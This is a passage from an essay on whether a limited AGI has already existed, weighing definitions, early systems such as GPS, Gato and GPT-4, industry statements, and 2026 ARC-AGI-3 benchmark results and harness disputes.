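In March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposed testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including learning, attention and social understanding, and comparing their results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That makes the human standard easier to beat at specialised tasks such as programming, which most of those adults can't do. But a weakness in any one of the ten faculties would show that a system could not match human generality, so it could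 no longer compensate by doing well at most tasks.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest assessment. It uses "AGI" to mean a Competent AGI, and says that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". Its examples of existing AI capabilities include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, so the assessment concerns recent systems rather than old chatbots.

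Genewein and colleagues' conclusion seems to reverse that of Morris and colleagues, who in 2023 classed the chatbots as general but weak. The two conclusions are compatible if generality depends on the level of performance required. A system can do nearly every task as well as an unskilled person but far fewer as well as a skilled one. The claim that a limited AGI has existed means that a system was general at the lower standard, which Genewein and colleagues don't deny.

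They do decline to call such a system an AGI. Shane Legg, who proposed the term and helped to write both papers, seems to decline too. In a December 2025 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he put the chance of a "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. If he thought even a minimal AGI was still to come, he can't have thought that ChatGPT was one in 2023, although a paper he co-wrote labelled it "Emerging AGI".

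Morris and colleagues' table lists LLMs as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks, such as writing short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this, saying that they placed current systems under "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI".

### Two early candidates

If a limited AGI needs neither skill nor polish, it might have existed long before ChatGPT. The oldest serious candidate is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created at the RAND Corporation in 1957 and described in a report in 1959. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, but it only did logic. With GPS they aimed at a universal problem solver. A person supplied the starting position, the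 permitted moves and the goal, and the program applied the same method to whatever it received:

1. Compare the current position with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Choose a move that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If something blocks the move, make removing the obstacle a new goal, and start again from step 1.
4. Otherwise make the move, and repeat until no difference remains.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The biggest disc is on the wrong peg but can't move while smaller discs are on top of it, so clearing those discs becomes the new goal. This method is called means–ends analysis, and people often use it, for example when they realise they can't drive to work until they find the car keys.

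GPS could in principle solve any problem that a person could write out in a suitable logical form, but in practice it managed only small formal problems, such as puzzles and proofs. Larger problems were out of reach because the number of possible sequences of moves grows too quickly. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves. Newell and Simon later claimed that a system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Their claim was about what such a system could do with the right program, and it doesn't imply that GPS was that program.

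GPS fails as a limited AGI because its range was too narrow and people did so much of the work. Someone who wanted it to write a letter to a landlord would first have had to define every possible state of the letter, every permitted change, and a formal test for a good letter, which is the hard part of the task. Morris and colleagues don't mention GPS, but they class the symbolic AI of that period as Emerging Narrow AI, and GPS belongs in that category too.

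Half a century later, another program came closer in one respect, because it could learn. It was based on AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. To choose an action, AIXI would have to consider every computable environment that fits its experience so far, and every possible future in each. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the two impossible steps with feasible ones:

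- To predict what will happen next, the program combines the predictions of a limited family of models, which look only at its recent actions and observations.
- To choose an action, it samples some possible futures instead of calculating all of them, and concentrates on the actions that have turned out best so far.

The team tested the program on small games and mazes, such as noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. A shorter companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), describes the test environments as unknown to the agent, so the agent had to learn how each one worked by playing. GPS could not do this, because a person had to specify the permitted moves.

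Veness and colleagues called their method a general agent and their results "encouraging", but they did not claim to have built an AGI, and it would be hard to argue that they had. The program handled only a few very simple environments and started from scratch in each, so an agent that has learned poker can't also play Pac-Man or explain either game.

A useful claim that an AGI has existed has to concern what a system has learned or can learn in practice, and the AIXI approximation learned a handful of toy problems. One could reply that the general system is the learning program and the poker player is only one of its products. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI itself. They say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison is with the algorithm that trains an LLM, not with the finished LLM. But if learning algorithms count as candidates, so does any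 simple method that could in principle learn anything, given enough time.

### GPT-3, Gato and GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was the first candidate that could take on a very wide range of tasks as a single trained system. It was capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French for the fourth. The title of OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, refers to learning from examples, not to AGI.

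In their paper on uneven ability, Morris and colleagues note that GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, did well at complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. It also worked only with text. GPT-3 had far more range than GPS or the AIXI approximation, but it was often bad at things most schoolchildren can do. It is close to what people mean by a limited AGI, and whether it qualifies as one depends on how many tasks it had to do adequately.

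DeepMind's Gato has a claim to being a limited AGI because of the number of tasks it could perform. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that, over 50 runs of each task, a single network averaged more than half an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. The same network also captioned images, held simple conversations and controlled a real robot arm.

The count of 604 tasks makes Gato sound more general than it was. Forty-five came from one collection in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, and 30 from another about controlling simple simulated bodies. Opening a drawer and closing a drawer may count as two tasks, but learning both rather than one hardly doubles a system's range. If the number of tasks were all that mattered, a program that could play 1,000 variants of chess would be more general than Gato.

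The "expert" in these results is also a specialist from Gato's training data, so half of an expert's score doesn't correspond to any percentile of human beings. Gato had trained on all 45 tasks in the robot-arm collection, and it passed half of the expert's score on 44 of them but 90% on only three. The results show that one network can hold many skills at once, which was a real achievement, but they don't show that it could learn a task left out of its training.

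The strongest historical claim is about GPT-4, and comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft based on early experiments. As quoted in Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*, they found that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and that its performance was "strikingly close to human-level". They concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

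Like "Emerging AGI", that conclusion is ambiguous about whether GPT-4 was already an AGI. It could have been one, as an early version of a word processor is a word processor, or not yet one, like an unfinished bridge. The view that a limited AGI has existed requires GPT-4 to be more like the word processor. It probably was, because people were already using it for a great variety of tasks, while a bridge is of no use until it is finished.

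The evidence that GPT-4 was "close to human-level" is much weaker than the evidence for its breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning. Their tests differed from the Microsoft team's, so this doesn't prove the team wrong about the problems it tried. But a system close to human level at new problems in general should have picked up at least a few of those points. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main partner, so its researchers had a stake in the result.

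Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current, considered frontier systems expert at coding tasks that take several hours, which GPT-3 could not have begun. On the limited view, these later models mainly affect the date of the first AGI. A limited AGI has existed since 2023 if GPT-4 was one, and even if GPT-4 fell slightly short, one of its successors may well have qualified.

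### Whether the bar can be low without being meaningless

A critic can object that "limited AGI" is an unstable idea. If almost any level of performance is enough, the General Problem Solver might qualify, which would mean AGI has existed since the 1950s. Almost nobody who asks whether AGI has arrived would accept that answer. But if a system has to perform as well as skilled people across most tasks, it is a human-level AGI, and the word "limited" adds nothing.

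Range and performance are separate standards for AGI, but the objection depends on treating them as one. GPS failed mainly because it could do so few kinds of task. On some of those tasks it probably beat an unskilled human, since most people have never learned formal logic, and that is all the Emerging level requires. Requiring a wide range therefore excludes GPS without raising the standard of performance.

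It helps to add a second condition, that the system can learn at least some tasks its makers didn't prepare it for. Otherwise engineers could build an "AGI" by bundling thousands of narrow programs behind a menu. Both conditions appear in a definition from Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, and neither was invented to exclude GPS or include ChatGPT. The definition, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes, asks for systems that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when they were built. It doesn't mention human performance.

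This is how the candidates fare if a limited AGI needs both range and some ability to learn:

| System | Range | New tasks | Limited AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Small formal problems | Only after a person formalises them | No |
| AIXI approximation | Small games and mazes | Learns each from scratch | No, far too narrow |
| GPT-3 | Most tasks that use text, many done badly | From a description or examples in the prompt | Borderline |
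| Gato | Games, robot control, captions, simple chat | The count of 604 covers only tasks it had trained on | Probably not |
| GPT-4 | Most tasks that use text, and some with images | From a description or examples in the prompt | Yes, if temporary learning counts |

The conditions therefore exclude some systems, and for different reasons, but not every graded scheme is this selective. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) calls the leading systems of its time "Embryonic AGI", a level at which a system usually equals or beats people at specific benchmark tasks. Deep Blue equalled the best human player at chess, so unless the scheme also requires a minimum range of tasks, its lowest level would include the kind of narrow program that AGI was meant to contrast with.

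Nobody can say exactly how much range is enough, but this hardly matters for most of these candidates. The gap between GPS and GPT-4 is so large that many different thresholds would separate them. GPT-3 and Gato are harder to classify, and it's reasonable to leave them as unclear cases.

GPT-4 could learn an unfamiliar card game from a description and play it badly, but it lost everything it had learned when the conversation ended. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* observes that many current systems learn only during training or within a prompt, and that robust behaviour requires them to retain new skills. If a limited AGI must retain new skills, GPT-4 was not one.

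Requiring lasting memory seems too strict for a limited AGI. Some people with severe amnesia can follow a conversation, reason about it and grasp a new rule, yet remember none of it the next day. They have a serious disability, but few people would say they have lost general intelligence. Lasting memory is a sensible requirement for human-level AGI because nearly every adult has it, but a system without it may still be a limited AGI, since "limited" allows for serious defects.

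The comparison is imperfect because a person with amnesia usually keeps decades of experience of acting in the world and can often still learn physical skills. Goertzel and Pennachin also asked for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and GPT-4 showed little self-understanding when it stated invented facts as confidently as real ones. So even the 2007 definition doesn't clearly include it. The case for counting GPT-4 as an AGI is good if the term requires only a wide range of abilities and some learning, but doubtful if a system must also know its own limits.

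### Whether the name does harm

Todd answers no to the question "Do we already have AGI?", but he accepts part of the limited view. He treats generality and capability as separate, continuous scales, and suggests GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, as a possible example of a general but weak system. He also grants that calling a current model an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than older AI. He objects mostly to what people would infer from the name.

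Todd calls insisting that AGI already exists "rhetorically deflationary", because people who hear that AGI has arrived see life going on much as before and conclude that it was never a big deal. He thinks this would leave them unprepared for a system that could do almost everything a person can. He expects AI with narrower abilities than people to remain a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas a full AGI could act as a worker itself, in effect enlarging the labour force. It could also do AI research and other science, which he thinks might compress 100 years of scientific progress into ten. Electricity, computers and the internet, by contrast, left economic growth at about 2% a year.

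The systems Todd describes are a long way from that. He thinks almost anyone could do better than them at a job that lasts longer than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine when a customer is trying to scam them. Some people reply that the systems already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that AGI hasn't been built yet if it still needs that software.

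That answer is a good objection to the claim that a human-level AGI exists, but a much weaker one to the claim that a limited AGI exists, because a system that can't organise a bathroom renovation may still be very general. The worry about deflation is irrelevant to whether such a system exists, since a name can be accurate and still mislead people. If koalas were bears, "koala bear" would be an accurate name even if it led people to expect them to attack.

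The best reply to Todd is that withholding the name "AGI" can also mislead. In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues point out that very uneven systems, if they excel in the right areas, could transform society long before any system has the minimum ability across tasks that AGI requires. Todd himself allows that an AI could be transformative if it were superb at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs. Someone who hears only that AGI doesn't exist yet might reasonably assume that the upheaval is still far off.

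The word "limited" ought to prevent the misunderstanding that Todd fears, but only if people keep it. Forrester announced that "AGI is here", then explained that it is "just barely competent". Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. The definition sets no human standard of performance, and Forrester calls the lowest stage "competent". On DeepMind's scale, no system has reached "Competent AGI". A reader who knows one scale would misunderstand a headline based on the other, which is some evidence for Todd's side. Todd recommends asking what definition a speaker is using and, where possible, replacing "AGI" with something specific, such as an AI that can automate AI research.

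## The view that the question has no definite answer

Some people doubt that there is a fact about whether an AGI has existed, though Chen and colleagues, their critics and the people who defend a limited AGI all assume there is one. Some of the doubters argue that a system can be general only relative to a particular set of tasks. Others think "AGI" is a vague term, like "tall", and others complain that people keep changing the standard. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

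### General at which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical paper from January 2026, argues that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement. Nobody can say whether Leeds is 200 miles away until they know where the journey starts. Likewise, the paper argues, a claim about AGI means nothing definite until the speaker specifies four things:

- which tasks count
- how often each task comes up, which the paper calls the task distribution
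- how to score performance
- how much computing time, memory, practice and outside help the system may use

The paper then sets nine conditions. The first is breadth, which in simplified notation is:

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark for a single task, and δ (delta) is the share of tasks the system is allowed to fail. The other eight conditions cover the system's abilities, such as learning during a task, using tools, and judging its own chances of success.

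Suppose the definition allows a 10% failure rate, and a system succeeds at 98% of writing and coding tasks but only 40% of tasks that require it to remember last week's work. If nine in ten tasks involve writing and coding, the system succeeds at about 92% of all tasks and passes. If only half do, the same system succeeds at 69% and fails.

The paper rejects one possible solution, counting every conceivable task equally, because of a result in learning theory called "no free lunch". The result is that every learning method does equally well on average over all possible patterns. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, for example, past tosses are no guide to the next one, and no method beats guessing. A system can only learn where there are regularities, so a tester has to favour tasks that have them. Legg and Hutter do this by giving simple environments more weight.

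The paper is right that generality is relative, but questions about many relative properties have definite answers. Whether a bridge is strong enough depends on the weight of traffic, so engineers specify the weight and calculate whether the bridge will hold it. By the paper's own account, the same is true of AGI, because a system either meets the conditions or doesn't once someone fixes the tasks, the scoring and the resources.

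People who ask about AGI have a rough selection of tasks in mind, the cognitive tasks that humans do. To prove that the verdict can change, the paper compares a test made up only of one task the system does well with a test made up only of one it does badly. These selections are much more extreme, and nobody would call a system general for doing one task over and over.

It matters more whether the verdict differs among the selections sensible people might make. A system that passes under all of them is an AGI for practical purposes, and one that fails under all of them isn't. Only a system with mixed results, like the one in the example, has no definite status until someone chooses one of the selections.

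The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof replaces part of the mix with a task that the system fails. But the theorem only guarantees that the system loses its status if the replaced part is larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the limit is 10%, a system that already fails 9.9% of tasks would lose its status after a tiny change. A system that fails 1% would keep it until the tester had replaced about 9% of the mix, so small changes only matter for systems that are close to the limit.

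### What the undecidability result rules out

*The Relativity of AGI* also claims to prove that no computer program could reliably certify an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's 1953 theorem. According to that theorem, no program can take the code of any other program and always report correctly whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

No program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. Someone could take any program, P, and build an agent that runs P first and acts like an AGI only after P finishes. The agent is an AGI if P eventually finishes and useless otherwise. A program that always identified AGI correctly could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

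The paper's version makes these assumptions:

- Every agent and every task has a finite description, and a computer can simulate the agent doing the task.
- Whether an agent is an AGI depends only on its behaviour, and not on how its code is written.
- At least one possible agent is an AGI and at least one isn't.
- The checker must always finish, and must be right about every possible agent.

The last assumption is much stronger than a practical test needs, because a tester wants an answer about one system, not about every program that anyone could write. No program can determine for every program whether it will finish, but a programmer can see that one that only prints "hello" will. A tester can draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed mix, and if the system succeeds at 980 of them, its true success rate on that mix is very probably between 97% and 99%. This isn't a mathematical proof,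 but people rarely require one of someone's competence before hiring them. The paper accepts that an agent can make measurable progress on finite benchmarks, but denies that the agent could certify its own performance on tasks it hasn't seen.

Rice's theorem may not apply to systems with limited resources. It concerns programs that might run forever, but the paper's agents have a budget. If the budget allows an hour per task, a checker can run the agent for an hour and see whether it succeeds. The agent that waits for P would then count as an AGI only if P finished within the hour, which the checker could find out by waiting. With a finite list of tasks, checking them all would be slow but possible in principle. The proof uses Rice's theorem without explaining why it would apply under such a limit.

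A question can also be undecidable and still have a definite answer. A program either finishes or runs forever, even if no method could tell which. The theorem assumes that every agent either is an AGI or isn't, so it can't support the view that there is no fact of the matter.

### Whether there was a first AGI

If "AGI" is vague in the way "tall" is, there may be no first AGI. In a line of a thousand children, each half a millimetre taller than the one before, the child at one end is clearly short and the child at the other is clearly tall, but nobody could point to the first tall child. Similarly, people who date AGI to 2020, 2023 or 2026 could agree about what every system could do and disagree only about when to start using the term.

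OpenAI's leaders have described their own experience in similar terms. In January 2025 Altman said of the company's five levels of progress that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He has also suggested that AGI might already have arrived with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after Astra launched. He said he and his colleagues had once expected that everyone would recognise the moment AGI arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

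Intelligence is also harder to compare than height. Anyone can rank two children by height, but if one system reasons better and another remembers better, there may be no fact about which is closer to human level. *Turing cycles* treats human-level intelligence as a complex mix of abilities. It objects more to Chen and colleagues' question than to their argument, because the answer could be yes in one sense and no in another.

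These points make it hard to date the first AGI, but they do much less to make it unclear whether one has existed. A visitor can see that the line contains a tall child without finding the first one. Whether an AGI has existed is unclear only if the most capable system so far is a borderline case. Developers also release models in steps, so one release could fall clearly short and the next could clearly qualify. Someone who says "yes in one sense, no in another" is giving two answers, and each may be definite once the speaker explains the sense.

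Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think the date of AGI's arrival wouldn't matter much. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built it. They argue that AGI doesn't mark a sudden change in what AI systems are like or in their effects, and that businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently if a company declared that it had built AGI, by whatever definition. As the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard summarises their view, the important effects of AI will depend on its gradual spread through society.

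Momentous events aren't always obvious, though. The first case of a pandemic usually goes unnoticed. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the effects, their argument is compatible with an AGI having existed for years. It gives a reason to care less about the answer, but it doesn't support the view that the question has no answer.

### Tasks that stop counting once a machine can do them

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in her book *Machines Who Think*, and a well-known joke defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the usual example. People once thought even weak chess programs demonstrated machine intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics said it had won by brute force, without understanding the game.

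If every task stopped being a requirement for AGI once a system could do it, no system could ever count as an AGI. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people may want to preserve a special role for humans.

The critics of Deep Blue had a reasonable objection because, as Chollet argues, skill at chess is poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine. It is sensible to change a test after discovering that it measures the wrong thing. The change looks more like an excuse if the new test would also exclude nearly all people, as a requirement to make revolutionary discoveries would.

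Altman makes a similar accusation about AGI. In 2025 he said that if someone could go back a few years and show people that year's ChatGPT, "most people would say that's AGI for sure" (AI Magazine, 2025). He may be right about their first reaction, but they would not yet have found out that the chatbot forgets what they teach it. The 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist also made a good first impression. Altman's claim can't be tested now, and he has a commercial interest in it because his company sells ChatGPT.

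### Companies that lower the bar

Critics make the opposite charge against companies, and Brockman's statements are the clearest example. In 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, used the charter's standard for AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Seven years later, Brockman ended the press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

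GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks, would have been the obvious evidence, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left it out. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the materials also contained no formal claim to have reached AGI.

The missing score doesn't show that Astra falls short of the 2019 definition. Brockman announced an AGI era without showing that the system met that definition, which he had helped to write, and he didn't propose an easier one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that he made the announcement ahead of a planned stock market listing, when the phrase could be worth a lot of money.

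The two charges can both be true, since some people may raise the standard while others lower it. Together they are a good reason to distrust casual verdicts in either direction, but they don't make the question unanswerable. Even if the definition keeps changing, a tester can still check a system against any one version of it. For example, a tester can take the 2019 definition, decide how to measure "most" work, and apply it to a system from 2026.

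### "Not a super useful term"

People at OpenAI have also questioned whether the term is worth using. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). According to AI Magazine, by June he was saying that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because even "the same person often will define it differently".

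The best-known remark came that August, when the presenters of CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked Altman whether GPT-5 had brought the world any closer to AGI and he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." In CNBC's report, republished by Newsio (2025), he explains that different companies use different definitions. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he reportedly went further days before the Astra launch, calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best.

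Brockman gave his version of this view at the Astra briefing, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange in The New Stack. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes it and concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

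A spiritual concept is convenient for a company because no test can show that a product falls short of it. But whatever Altman's motives, his reason is fair, because companies do define "AGI" differently, and that makes it a poor word for telling the public what a model can do.

Questions about AGI can have definite answers even though people define the term differently. "Football" means one game in Manchester and another in Dallas, but whether either city hosted a match last Saturday still has a definite answer. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, GPT-5 is not AGI, because it fell well short of their pass mark. Other people could reasonably choose a different pass mark. They would then be answering a different question, and both answers could be correct.

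### Disagreements that survive without the word

Some disputes about AGI would disappear if nobody used the word, because the two sides already agree about what the system can do. Other disputes would remain. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether it is enough for an LLM to write notes to itself, or whether an AGI has to learn continually. Brockman considered the method a detail and said it matters whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to what they need. Someone could accept that standard and still doubt that notes meet it. An assistant with good notes might remember how the office files its invoices but never get any better at spotting a wrong one. Whether it improves is a question of fact that doesn't depend on what anyone means by "AGI".

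People who describe AI differently can also expect similar systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", which sounds like a denial that anything like AGI is coming. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI systems that company heads could consult on most or all of their big decisions. According to the post, such a system would seem to be an AGI, or very nearly one. If Narayanan does expect such systems, his disagreement with people who predict AGI may be more about how quickly the rest of society will change than about what the systems will be able to do.

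## Evidence on learning unfamiliar tasks

Nearly everyone in this dispute expects a general system to handle unfamiliar tasks. The main test of that ability in 2026 has been ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. When the foundation released the games in March, the best model scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

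### Games without instructions

Chollet's earlier grid puzzles gave a few worked examples and asked for one more answer. In the new games, as ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to find things out by acting:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees a picture, and a model receives the same grid as text.
2. The player chooses one action. Depending on the game, the choices include up to five keys, an undo button, and clicking on a cell.
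3. The game shows what changed, then waits. Nothing moves until the next action, so fast reflexes don't help.
4. When the player reaches a winning position, the next level begins. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what earlier ones introduced.

People and models get the same short prompt, which tells them that they are playing a game and should try to win. ARC Prize doesn't tell them what the keys do, which shape they control or what counts as winning, because it wants to measure their ability to work this out. A player told to "push the red blocks onto the grey squares" would only have to plan the moves. Without that instruction, the player has to press a key, see a block slide, guess the rule and test the guess.

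The designers follow Chollet's rule that tests should require only inborn knowledge, so they avoid even conventions such as green for "go". They also aim for levels that random play would win at most once in 10,000 tries, though they allow some opening levels to be easier.

ARC Prize lets anyone play 25 of the 135 games and keeps the other 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public games should help less than practice questions do for an ordinary exam.

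### How ARC Prize scores a player

ARC Prize counts the moves a player makes while meeting a level for the first time. This covers both the moves spent finding out how the level works and the moves spent winning it. Thinking is free. The score for a level is:

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

"Human moves" is roughly the median number of moves taken by people who finished that level. If that number is 10, a model that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. In this example, ARC Prize would stop the attempt at 50 moves to save money. A level the model doesn't finish scores 0. Later levels count for more, with the fifth weighted five times as much as the first. A model can earn a little extra on a level by beating the human figure, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

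Because the scoring squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, a model that finished every level of every game but always took twice as many moves as the human median would score only 25%.

### Why people score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Usually ten or slightly more people tried each game. Each person could try a game only once and had about 20 minutes to finish it.

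ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the same scale as the models. That average includes people who gave up, while the human figure in the formula comes only from people who succeeded.

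Suppose ten people try a game with a single level. Five give up, and the others finish in 16, 18, 20, 25 and 40 moves. The median finisher took 20 moves, so the five finishers score 100%, 100%, 100%, 64% and 25%. The average for all ten people is 39%, even though the game counts as solved by humans. Human results of 100% and 48% can both be correct for the same reason.

A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing a measure because it gives the desired result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, but the March models still scored far below the human average of 48%.

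The test could also include, by chance, some games that most people can't solve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem about the previous version. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. But half of the failed attempts ended within six minutes. Some people probably gave up on games they could have finished, so 48% may understate what people can do when they try.

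### From 0.50% to 99.9%

This is how the record rose on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models, with its Standard harness.

| Model | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not rise steadily. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the record Opus 4.6 had set in March. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported a score almost four times the record Sol had set the same month.

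Astra's 99.9% comes from a different harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. An LLM keeps nothing between requests, so each request for a move must include whatever the model should take into account. According to OpenAI, the official harness in July sent back a record of past moves with the brief notes the model had written beside them. The harness discarded the private reasoning that the model produces before each reply. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

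ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* names two things that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra:

- Its private reasoning from earlier requests. OpenAI keeps this hidden, so ARC Prize can pass it back to Astra but can't read it.
- A condensed version of the older conversation. When the record grows too long, the software compresses it instead of deleting the oldest part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

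ARC Prize mentions no hints about the games. The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what information carries over from one move to the next. For example, Astra might work out at move 12 that a gate opens when two blocks line up, but reply with only the move. It would lose that discovery by move 13 with the Standard harness but keep it with the Provider Adapter.

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% score came from two settings below the highest, where Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% when it could use its earlier work.

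ARC Prize's own results for Astra cover six reasoning settings, with scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave one of these scores, 98.6%, and the published version gave another, 99.9%. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford blamed this and other shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until the score peaks. In this case, choosing the best setting raised the score very little.

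### Is the memory outside help?

ARC Prize has a good case for the Standard harness. The harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model write down anything for later use. A model that discovers something and doesn't record it has shown a real weakness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Outsiders also can't check exactly what the hidden reasoning carries over.

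OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs ChatGPT the same way, so a test that deletes that reasoning measures a system nobody uses. The human testers remembered what they were thinking one move earlier, and they would surely have done worse if they had lost their memory after every key press.

Chollet has largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He admits that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

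Chollet's rule distinguishes general memory from software that engineers write for these particular games. ARC Prize had reason to distrust such game-specific software. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

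In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) get close to a perfect score without changing any model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. But because they report the result themselves and ran a second model on games where the first did badly, it is weak evidence about either model.

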